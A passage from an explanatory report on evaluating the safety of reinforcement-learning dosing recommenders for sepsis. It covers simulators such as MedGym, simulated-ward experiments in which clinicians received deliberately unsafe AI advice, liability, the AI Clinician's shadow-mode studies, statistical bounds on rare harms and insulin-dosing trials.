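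A patient who survived scored 100 and one who died scored 0, so the values below read as estimated survival rates in per cent. The clinicians' value was 94.1, which matches the actual mortality of 5.9%. These are the results for the more stable of the two training methods that Sun and Tang tried:

| Step in the test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy | Effective sample size |
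|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 26–50 |
| 2 hours | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 45–81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 144–163 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 306–341 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall. The evidence for this is weak, because the confidence intervals within each row overlap and 15 of the 16 include the clinicians' value. The highest estimate, 97.6 for the four-hour policy, is also based on the smallest effective sample in its row.

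The last column is more useful for a safety case. The test set held about 2,750 stays, but with one-hour steps no estimate had an effective sample size above about 50 patients. Developers who shorten the steps to get the timing right therefore lose much of their ability to evaluate the agent from records. They would have a greater need for a simulator that includes the hazards they are worried about.

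### How MedGym scores safety

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent candidate for simulating sepsis patients, a benchmark built from MIMIC-III with 770 virtual patients, each based on one real patient's record. A set of simplified equations describes how oxygen, lactate and other measurements affect one another, and a neural network learns corrections to them from the record. The model can predict the patient's state after any length of time, so the agent doesn't have to act at fixed time steps.

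MedGym separates the benefit of treatment from its safety. The reward is based on a score of organ failure, while a safety cost counts how many of three limits the patient or the treatment has crossed:

$$c=\mathbf{1}(\text{vasopressor}\ge\bar v)+\mathbf{1}(\text{lactate}\ge 4.0)+\mathbf{1}(\text{oxygen saturation}\le 88\%)$$

Each term is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and v̄ is a maximum dose. Lactate is in mmol per litre, and its limit is much stricter than the 8.5 in the same team's experiments with adaptive timing. The sum is easy to understand, but a lactate of 4.1 counts the same as one of 12, and a high vasopressor dose, even one the patient needs, counts as much as a dangerous lack of oxygen.

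Keeping the two scores separate reveals a possible conflict between them. When agents trained for individual patients could choose the time of their next decision, the average organ-failure score improved from 6.41 to 6.20, but the share of time with lactate below 4 fell from 97.5% to 96.0%. Agents trained on groups of similar patients showed the same pattern, with that share falling from 91.5% to 88.4%. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and the researchers trained each policy only once, so the conflict is unconfirmed.

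A bigger problem is that the sepsis version of MedGym leaves out blood pressure, so neither scenario A nor scenario B can occur in it. Its six measurements are oxygen saturation, arterial oxygen, bilirubin, level of consciousness, urine output and lactate. The organ-failure score assesses circulation only by the vasopressor dose, and the reward deducts a further penalty for the drug. An agent that gives no vasopressor therefore gets the best possible circulation score, however low the patient's blood pressure would have been.

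A second version, fitted to a synthetic dataset on acute low blood pressure, does include MAP, with a target range of 65 to 80. Its main safety measure is the share of time with MAP at or above 65, so a patient whose MAP the agent has raised to 120 counts as safe. One group of agents produced an average MAP of 81, above the target range, and this measure would not have distinguished them from agents that kept MAP within the range.

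### Hazards that a simulator leaves out

A simulated patient can come to harm only in ways that the equations or the data allow, which can be misleading. In MedGym's starting equation for arterial oxygen, the fluid term is positive, so more fluid means more oxygen. But in the trial by Peake and colleagues, giving more fluid left more patients with fluid in their lungs, which lowers oxygen. The neural network may correct the equation where the records show this effect, but if an agent gives far more fluid than clinicians did, the network will have no records to learn from at those doses.

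Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a close fit to the records does not validate the model for other treatments, and that a second hospital's records would not solve the problem. They describe MedGym as a benchmark for comparing algorithms, not as a validated stand-in for real patients. The data behind the model also have a timing problem. The model runs in continuous time, but the team first placed the measurements on a regular grid and filled the gaps with the last known value.

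Many hazards on Jia and colleagues' list are absent from such models. The simulation has no infusion line to kink, no second patient whose blood results could end up in the wrong file, and no nurse who misreads the dose. Developers can add some of these faults, for instance by feeding the agent false blood pressures and watching what it recommends. But they can add only the faults they have thought of, so hazards missing from the list are also missing from the simulator.

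Insulin dosing is in a much better position. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the UVA/Padova simulator, which has 300 virtual patients in its full version, as a substitute for animal studies before human trials, including trials of an artificial pancreas, which adjusts insulin automatically. This acceptance does not automatically extend to the modified version that Frost and colleagues used, and even the original simulator does not replace human trials.

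Type 1 diabetes is well suited to simulation because one measurement, glucose, matters most. Glucose depends largely on insulin and food, whose effects researchers can study directly by giving known amounts. Sepsis starts from many infections, affects several organs at once, and changes with antibiotics, ventilation and surgery as well as with fluids and vasopressors. No sepsis simulator has the standing with regulators that diabetes simulators have. Wang and colleagues say that to make a stronger claim for their simulator, they would need data from treatment experiments, records that cover a wider range of treatments (with suitable causal assumptions), or independent checks of the physiology.

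The developers of a sepsis agent have good reason to stop if it fails in simulation, provided the simulator represents the hazard involved correctly. They learn much less from a pass than the developers of an insulin pump would.

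## Clinicians tested with safe and unsafe recommendations

Developers who can't rule out dangerous advice often rely on the doctor to reject it. In Jia and colleagues' safety case, the doctor was one of the barriers against a sudden dose change, but no data supported that part of the argument. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), on another RL agent for sepsis, gives the same assurance in one sentence, stating that treatment decisions "remain under clinician oversight and responsibility".

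In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors act as a barrier to unsafe recommendations by deliberately giving bad advice to 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward.

### A ward round with planted errors

Each physician visited six simulated patients with sepsis. The room contained a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the nurse. After assessing each patient, the physician prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed the AI's doses, and the physician answered the same questions again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

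The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves so the wording and the size of each error were the same for everyone. The unsafe ones were extreme under- or overdoses, such as a large vasopressor increase for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. The physicians believed the system was real and had performed well on past records, but that nobody had tested it prospectively. Each saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one. This produced 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe recommendations.

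| Physician's response | Unsafe recommendations | Safe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
| Would stop it or asked for a senior opinion | 92% | – |

Physicians clearly told the two kinds of advice apart, but they would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through. They had asked for a senior opinion on about seven of these, so about six would have gone unquestioned. The study's abstract says physicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, but only the 92% includes requests for a senior opinion. Including those requests would raise the figure for safe recommendations to at least 36%.

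Counting a request for help as a rejection also assumes that the senior colleague would spot the error. Physicians with at least five years in intensive care stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves, and those with less experience stopped 79%, but the difference was not significant. The junior physicians asked for a second opinion much more often (70% against 28%), and so stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations, compared with 91% for the seniors. The junior physicians' result therefore depends on having someone to ask. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors might use some tools only when senior advice is available.

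In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians (5%), both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. With so few physicians, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 18%.

Jia and colleagues had counted the nurse as a barrier too. In the simulated ward, the only two changes of mind were towards the unsafe dose. But only a minority of the 38 physicians can have accepted the unsafe recommendation before the nurse spoke, so the experiment shows little about how often a nurse would correct a doctor who had missed an error. Nurses may also accept bad advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment, mainly with nurses, in which participants accepted half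 of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than correct ones.

### Explanations and eye movements

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Unsafe advice drew 37% more fixations to the AI screen than safe advice (962 against 704). Physicians did not look back at the monitor, the chart or the patient more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. But they had just examined all three and may not have needed a second look to recognise an extreme dose.

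The screen also displayed four explanations:

- how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than the alternatives'
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most influential patient features
- the three past cases that had most influenced the agent's training

Physicians fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real. The explanations were also identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so reading them closely would not have exposed the error. The experiment therefore can't show that good explanations fail to protect patients. Physicians' ratings of the explanations had no relation to how much they looked at them, which does show that developers shouldn't judge explanations by asking doctors.

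An earlier experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors found the same mismatch (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. Depending on the patient, the doctor saw no advice, other doctors' doses, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with a list of influential features.

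| Information shown | Average difference in fluid dose from the no-advice group (mL per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors' experience and attitude to AI did not clearly predict how closely they followed the advice. Asking doctors how they feel about AI would therefore be a poor way for a hospital to identify those most likely to follow bad advice. The AI's advice shifted prescriptions more than peers' suggestions did, but this doesn't prove that doctors trusted the AI more, because the two sources suggested different doses.

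Supporting information can make clinicians less likely to reject wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered questions with help from a language model. When a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if the model gave no supporting citation, but only 35% if it gave one. Answering questions is a different task from setting doses, but the result suggests that developers should test explanations on wrong advice before listing them as a safety barrier.

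### Doctors who accept half of the advice

A doctor can reject a recommendation and still move towards it. In the simulated ward, physicians changed their prescription after seeing the AI's doses in 46% of trials. Their vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.01 µg/kg/min after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues write that unsafe advice had less influence, which is true of fluid (40 mL an hour after unsafe advice, 80 after safe) but not of vasopressors. An extreme suggestion leaves the doctor more room to move, and the shift as a fraction of the gap between the doctor's first dose and the AI's did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The absolute change in dose still affects the patient, and a count of stopped recommendations misses it.

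Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, listened to 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud while they treated four patients from past records, three of them with advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The researchers deliberately chose cases where the agent disagreed with usual practice. They sorted the clinicians into four groups:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Behaviour |
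|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | The advice never changed their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts of the advice and changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | They followed at least part of the advice every time |

Half of the clinicians therefore negotiated, which creates a hazard that testing the agent alone cannot reveal, because a doctor can combine parts of two acceptable plans into an unsafe one. One patient was a 76-year-old woman with low blood pressure. The agent recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluid, while most senior doctors who saw her without advice chose more fluid and no change in vasopressor. Either plan treats the low pressure, but a doctor who took the agent's advice on fluid and kept to their own habit on vasopressors would increase neither. This combination is hypothetical,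 but in 14 of their 36 decisions the negotiators agreed with the agent about one treatment and not the other. A constraint on the agent's pair of doses does not prevent such combinations.

Negotiation can also improve poor advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports an off-policy estimate that favoured its model overall. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 228 US critical-care physicians chose treatments for complex cases, where the same model tended to do badly. Five specialists had already rated every option without seeing the model's advice.

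| Advice shown | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation still did far better than the recommendation itself. They chose the model's exact plan more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%). They were about as likely to choose it when it was poor as when it was good, which suggests some automation bias. But when the advice was poor, many picked a neighbouring plan, often a better one. According to *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, disagreement with the model probably prompted them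 to reconsider the case.

Warnings about bad options worked less well. When the model wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing the treatments it warned against fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Developers who add a filter that warns physicians about dangerous doses should therefore test its false warnings as well as its correct ones.

### Why 1.9% times 17% is not the risk

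In the earlier count of unsafe scenarios, 1.9% of the retrained AI Clinician's decisions were unsafe. If doctors miss 17% of unsafe recommendations, it is tempting to multiply:

$$0.019\times 0.17\approx 0.003$$

The result is about 0.3%, or three dangerous recommendations getting past the doctor in every 1,000 made. Even this rate would add up, because a patient in intensive care needs many decisions. If the 18,929 unsafe decisions came from the AI Clinician's original 17,083 admissions, doctors would miss about 3,200 of them, or nearly one for every five patients.

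But the product is not a valid estimate of risk. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{unsafe and missed})=P(\text{unsafe})\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{unsafe})$$

The last term has to be the rate at which doctors miss this agent's errors under the conditions in which they will use it, but the 17% comes from different errors and conditions.

Nagendran and colleagues planted extreme doses to find "lower bounds" on how often doctors follow dangerous advice, so doctors would probably miss subtler errors more often. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

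A third of the recommendations in the simulated ward were unsafe, compared with about one in 53 in the AI Clinician count. A doctor who has seen 50 sensible doses in a row may check the next one less carefully. But frequent errors don't guarantee careful checking, since the radiologists were misled even though 12 of the last 40 suggestions they received were wrong.

The physicians also had no time pressure and no other patients, and they had to choose a dose before seeing the AI's, as in the workflow that Jia and colleagues proposed. They could therefore hardly make an omission error, in which a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them. They were then asked directly whether they would stop the recommendation, which gave them a reminder to check that busy clinicians don't get. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis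 of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

Finally, the two failures may be linked. Multiplying by a single miss rate assumes that doctors are equally good at catching every kind of error the agent makes. But at least 12,070 of the retrained agent's unsafe decisions belonged to scenario A, untreated low blood pressure, where clinicians themselves had withheld treatment 54% of the time. Suppose doctors accepted the agent's advice to withhold treatment at that same rate, and missed 17% of its other 6,859 unsafe decisions:

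$$\frac{0.54\times 12{,}070+0.17\times 6{,}859}{984{,}269}\approx 0.8\%$$

This is more than twice the original figure. The complex vignettes support the suspected link, because both the model and the unaided physicians often failed to choose a top-rated treatment in those cases.

The risk could also be lower than 0.3%, because many scenario A decisions may have been harmless, and a senior colleague or a nurse may catch what the first doctor misses. Physicians were also asked about stopping an AI that acts automatically. With an advisory system, a physician who would not have intervened can still prescribe a different dose, and most probably would. Among the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data, final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 µg/kg/min away from the unsafe recommendation. So 0.3% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk, and a safety case shouldn't use it as either.

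### Rejecting whatever looks unusual

Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In the experiment this cost nothing, but it would matter in a hospital where unsafe advice is rare. Suppose 1.9% of 10,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors stop them at the rates from the simulated ward:

| | Number | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 190 | 158 |
| Safe | 9,810 | 2,845 |

Doctors would reject 18 safe recommendations for every unsafe one they caught. If they mostly rejected doses unlike their own, the rejected safe recommendations would include many of the cases where the agent could have improved treatment. A doctor has no sure way to tell a better dose from a worse one when both look odd. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

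The think-aloud sessions suggest that doctors reject advice for being unusual. Eight clinicians expected the agent to follow the guidelines, and five, possibly including some of the same people, judged it by their own practice. One clinician said "We never jump straight to vasopressors" when the agent recommended doing that. The rejection was reasonable because the clinician was following the guideline, but the clinician would have rejected the recommendation even if it had been right.

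Training doctors to be more suspicious doesn't solve the problem of unsafe recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for fluid treatment, recommends that doctors assess the patient themselves before seeing the AI's advice and practise with deliberately wrong recommendations. Both should help them catch errors, but practice with wrong advice could also lead them to reject more good advice. Doctors already override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, according to figures in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). If they also dismissed most of a recommender's advice, it would do little to help or protect patients.

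Physicians who adapted the advice in the 2026 vignettes used it as a prompt to think again, and their success offers a partial solution. But the experiment measured success by the ratings of five specialists, so if the agent had found a treatment better than current expert opinion, they would have marked it as a mistake.

### Responsibility without control

The person who makes the final decision usually has to answer for it. Habli and colleagues examine whether this is fair, using two conditions that many philosophers set for moral responsibility. The person must have had control over the decision (the control condition) and must have understood it and its likely consequences well enough (the epistemic condition).

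A doctor using the AI Clinician meets both conditions for the final choice to accept or reject a recommendation. But the software has already interpreted the patient's data, and the doctor can neither steer that process nor see how it led to the dose. The software may have incomplete data and recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. The doctor can catch that error at the bedside, but not one hidden in the calculation. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved, including the developers, fully meets the two conditions, and that developers and safety engineers should share the accountability.

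The usual reply is that clinicians remain accountable because they make the final judgement. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* gives a legal version of this reply, in which clinicians who use an assistive tool are liable even when the AI made the error, because they can assess the case independently. The experiments support that premise fairly well for extreme doses when doctors have time and have already formed their own view. They support it much less for complex cases, where unaided physicians chose a top-rated treatment less than half the time, and for doctors too busy to work out a dose first.

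Holding the doctor accountable also does not in itself strengthen the barrier. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the doctor to a heat sink, the part of a machine that absorbs unwanted heat. NHS England's guidance requires a professional to make the final decision and allows the law to hold that person responsible for it. Suing a software company over a defective product is difficult and expensive in England, so injured patients have good reason to pursue the doctor and the hospital instead. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that developers who face no liability have little incentive to make their systems safer than profit requires.

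Lawton and colleagues would prefer software that predicts the effects of several treatments and leaves the choice to the doctor and the patient. This would give doctors more control over a decision they are accountable for, but it may not lead to better treatment. The closest format in the 2026 vignettes was a short list of options to consider. It produced almost the same share of top-rated choices as no advice, and some physicians found it confusing when the options contradicted each other.

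## Evidence from real hospitals before routine use

The doctors in the simulated ward had a working monitor, a complete chart and one patient at a time. In a real unit, sensors come loose, laboratory results arrive late, and a nurse may have changed the dose since the software last read it. Developers can introduce a recommender into a real unit in four steps.

| Step | What the developers do | Hazards that first become visible |
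|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Run the model on a new hospital's past records | Different units, variables the hospital doesn't record, different patients and treatment habits |
| Shadow mode | Run it on live data and hide the output from the treating doctors | Missing data feeds, late results, frozen software, patients unlike any in the training data |
| Supervised display | Show the advice to doctors, who still decide | Advice that arrives after the decision, disrupted routines, reliance on the software |
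| Randomised trial | Give advice for some patients, chosen at random, and compare outcomes | Harm too rare or too indirect for anyone to notice in a single patient |

During transfer and shadow mode, nobody's treatment depends on the recommender's output, so developers can find and repair faults without risk to patients. But the patients are responding to their doctors' doses, so a recommender could run in shadow mode for years without producing direct evidence of what its own doses do.

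### Moving the AI Clinician from Boston to London

The AI Clinician learned from patients in Boston, but its developers want to use it in British hospitals. HDR UK's *Retrospective Validation of the AI Clinician Algorithm for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, an entry in a catalogue of health-data projects, describes their plan to run it on past records from Imperial's hospitals. They planned to check whether patients who happened to receive the recommended doses did better, the same weak comparison that Komorowski and colleagues made in 2018.

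The team also planned to retrain the model on the British data. Retraining may well suit the model to the new patients, but it produces a different policy, so the team would have to repeat Festor and colleagues' counts of unsafe decisions. The entry gives an approval date of December 2021 and lists no publications.

Mismatched units are a simple example of what can go wrong in a transfer. British laboratories report creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, in micromoles per litre, while American ones use milligrams per decilitre. A British value of 194 is 2.2 in American units. Without conversion, the model receives a number 88 times too high, which a basic range check would catch. Errors in urea are harder to detect. A British value of 20 mmol per litre suggests failing kidneys and corresponds to 56 mg per decilitre in the American measurement, but an unconverted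 20 would look almost normal. Correcting the research dataset doesn't correct the live feed, because different software may supply it.

Differences between the patients are harder to correct. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) compared intensive-care patients in Utrecht with those in the American MIMIC-III database to see whether a warning score could be transferred between them. Septic shock occurred in 31.3% of the Utrecht patients and 23.3% of the MIMIC-III patients, and it also developed at different times.

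Developers can often adjust a warning score for a hospital whose patients have a higher overall risk. The same adjustment would not be enough for the AI Clinician, which chooses a dose based on how Boston patients in the same state fared on each dose. If the London patients in that state are ill for different reasons, another dose may be better for them.

Hospitals don't always wait for such checks. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that when independent researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that predicts sepsis, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). Only 12% of its alerts were correct.

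### XP1: the AI Clinician in shadow mode

Imperial planned XP1, its first study of the AI Clinician in working hospitals, for two London hospital trusts, its own and University College London Hospitals. *AI Clinician XP1*, the NHS Health Research Authority's summary of the study, describes software that processes patients' electronic records in real time without showing the results to the doctors on duty. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022.

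A republished trial registration (Syfrah, 2022) lists five primary outcomes that the researchers planned to record. The two technical outcomes are the percentage of essential and optional data fields available around the clock and how often the system responded late, dropped out or froze. The other three are the doses patients received, their hourly organ-failure scores and their mortality.

The remaining outcome is the judgement of experienced intensive-care doctors working in the background. Each evaluator enters the fluid and vasopressor rates they would give, sees the AI's rates, and then enters their own again. They also rate the AI's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". This is a sensible way to find bad recommendations that nobody had defined beforehand. But the registration doesn't include a count of the four unsafe scenarios, although the software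 could count at least the two that depend only on blood pressure and doses. If evaluators share the usual habit of leaving mildly low blood pressure untreated, they may also rate the AI's undertreatment as appropriate.

It is unclear how closely XP1 would imitate live use. *AI Clinician XP2*, the follow-up study's registration as reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes XP1 as showing batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. Doctors reviewing a batch can spot an unreasonable dose, but they don't have to wait for a late blood result or decide before the patient's condition changes.

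XP1 also excludes patients who are not receiving full active care, those whom doctors expect to die within 24 hours, and those admitted after planned surgery. This keeps end-of-life decisions from distorting the comparison. But in routine use, either the software or the staff would have to recognise these patients every time. Another criterion is a stay of more than 24 hours in intensive care, and nobody can know when a patient arrives whether the stay will last that long.

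The researchers expected to finish in August 2024. When the registration was last updated, in October 2023, Imperial was recruiting and University College London Hospitals had not started. The XP2 registration, submitted nine months earlier, already describes XP1's safety check in the past tense. The team does not appear to have published results from either study, so hospitals can't tell what that check found.

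### What 15 participants can rule out

Suppose XP1 ends without a single instance of some harmful event. The true rate could still be well above zero, because a small study can miss an uncommon event by luck. If the event happens to each patient with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

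$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

XP1's planned enrolment is 15 patients. The approximation gives 3/15, or 20%, and the exact formula gives 18%. Even if none of the 15 patients had the event, the result would therefore be compatible with a true rate of more than one in six.

Even that bound assumes all 15 participants are patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* labels them "estimated patients", but the eligibility criteria cover both patients and evaluating doctors, and the XP2 registration counts both groups in one total. If five of the 15 were doctors, the exact bound for the ten patients would be 26%.

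To support a claim that fewer than 1 patient in 10,000 comes to harm, the developers would need

$$n\approx\frac{3}{0.0001}=30{,}000$$

patients without a single event. One event would raise the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, and the number of patients needed to about 47,000. Yet a rate of 1 in 10,000 is hardly extravagant as a safety target. The registration gives 250,000 sepsis cases a year in the UK, so if doctors used the system for all of them, 25 people would be harmed annually.

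Counting recommendations instead of patients lowers the bound less than the larger count suggests, because consecutive recommendations for one patient are far from independent. If each of 15 patients received hourly advice for two days, there would be 720 recommendations, and treating them as independent would give a bound of 3/720, or 0.4%. With 48 recommendations per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides the sample by 24.5, which leaves the equivalent of 29 independent recommendations and a bound of about 10%.

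In shadow mode, doctors never see the software's advice, so a study should count unsafe recommendations rather than harm caused by the software. Unsafe recommendations may be common enough for a small study to find. At the retrained AI Clinician's rate of 1.9%, 720 recommendations would include about 14 unsafe ones. A study of XP1's size could therefore easily detect a recommender that unsafe, but it could not show that a recommender meets the safety standard of 1 in 10,000.

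### XP2: advice at the bedside

XP2 was to show the AI Clinician's advice in real time on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive-care units (three at Imperial and one at University College London Hospitals). Patients had to be within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. At each use, the doctor would say whether the recommended dose seemed appropriate, too high or too low, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically.

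Several of the outcomes in Syfrah (2023) measure how well the software fits into the ward's work. The researchers would count how many patients the system identified each week and how often doctors used it for each patient, and would log delays and outages. Staff had a separate form for technical faults, outside the AI application. It would still work if a server outage took the application down, so the records would be less likely to miss the worst failures.

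XP2 is registered as observational, but the software can influence treatment if a doctor changes a prescription after seeing its advice. The study has no control group, so if a patient deteriorated after such a change, nobody could tell whether the advice had contributed. A control group isn't needed for the study's stated aim, which is to test feasibility before a large randomised trial. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* sets a higher standard, calling for prospective tests with safety-focused endpoints before such tools guide resuscitation.

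Only doctors would take part in the study, although nurses usually adjust the doses at the bedside; studies of nurses were to follow. The study was to enrol 64 patients and doctors in total between February and June 2023. Its registration has not changed since February 2023, so it is unclear whether the study began.

### Nurses who objected to the fluid

A small interview study gives some idea of how nurses might respond. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) recruited five intensive-care clinicians and three nurses from Imperial's hospitals (the abstract gives the total as nine). Some of them worked through the record of a 45-year-old woman with severe sepsis. At three points, they explained what they would do before and after seeing the AI Clinician's advice.

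| Hours after start | MAP | Vasopressor given | AI's vasopressor | Fluid given | AI's fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 32 | 190 |
| 7 | 99 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 136 | 252 |
| 10 | 96 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 137 | 273 |

The published case lists doses without units, but they make sense as micrograms per kilogram per minute for the vasopressor and millilitres per hour for the fluid. If so, the AI recommended about twice as much fluid as the patient was getting at seven and ten hours, for a woman who was passing very little urine. One junior nurse rejected the extra fluid for fear of overload, and another nurse would have reduced it because the blood pressure had already reached its target. A senior nurse accepted the fluid on condition that staff kept watching the urine output.

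Festor and colleagues' scenario D, which covers excess fluid, would not have flagged this advice. The last two fluid doses exceed its limit of 240 mL an hour, but the scenario applies only when the patient's fluid balance is above 10, and this patient's was 6 (presumably litres). The nurses noticed a possible hazard that this rule does not cover.

Another problem in the four-hour row is the sudden change in vasopressor dose. The patient was on 0.20 when the advice appeared, and a doctor who followed it would have cut the dose by 95% at once, although the patient's MAP was only 6 above the usual target and lactate was 11.8. A test on the agent alone could miss this, because the agent's own doses hardly vary over time and comparing its consecutive recommendations would show no jump. The jump arises when a patient passes from the clinicians' doses to the software's, so a safety check should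 compare each recommendation with the dose the patient is actually receiving.

One newly qualified doctor said they would follow the AI at night only if its advice agreed with their own view and seemed sensible, and would still prefer a colleague's opinion. Software used this way would rarely harm patients or change their treatment. Micocci and colleagues studied one case with few participants, so they can identify such reactions but not estimate how common they are.

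### Insulin recommenders that reached patients

Testing of RL has progressed further in diabetes. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes an agent that learned insulin dosing by interacting with a model of patients. The researchers tested it first in simulation, then in a blinded comparison with doctors, where it did better than junior and intermediate-level physicians, and then in a trial with 16 hospital patients.

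Average daily blood glucose in those patients fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre, and none had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). Both results are encouraging, but the trial had no control group. Glucose often falls in hospital under ordinary treatment, because staff control the diet and adjust the insulin daily, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement was due to the agent. With no events in 16 patients, the upper bound on the risk of severe hypoglycaemia is 17%.

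A later trial did include a control group but, judging by its descriptions, did not test RL. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) compared a machine-learning system with senior physicians who set insulin doses themselves. The trial randomised 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three centres, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025).

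The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in which glucose stayed in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI and 73.6% with physicians over five days. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse with the AI to 8.0 better, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse than the physicians. No severe glucose events occurred, but if half the patients had the AI, the true rate among patients treated with it could still be as high as about 4%.

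*AI Tool Matches Senior Endocrinologists in Insulin Titration Accuracy* (Baranwal, 2025) reports that doctors adopted 99% of the system's recommendations. In the simulated sepsis ward, by contrast, doctors would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Insulin doses are easier to judge, and the advice may have been good. But because doctors rejected so few recommendations, the trial mainly tested the algorithm's own doses and provides almost no evidence that doctors would have caught a dangerous one.

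Another trial, *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, gave 84 people with type 1 diabetes either weekly dose advice or a calculator that did not adapt to them. After 12 weeks, long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) had improved by 0.40 percentage points more with the advice. The system used Bayesian statistics, not RL.

No randomised trial of an RL recommender for sepsis appears to have been published. One of the closer candidates is an RL model for starting vasopressin as a second vasopressor. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that patients whose care matched the model's advice died less often, and that the researchers are still planning to introduce it in real clinical settings.

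### Why the trial has to be randomised, and how large

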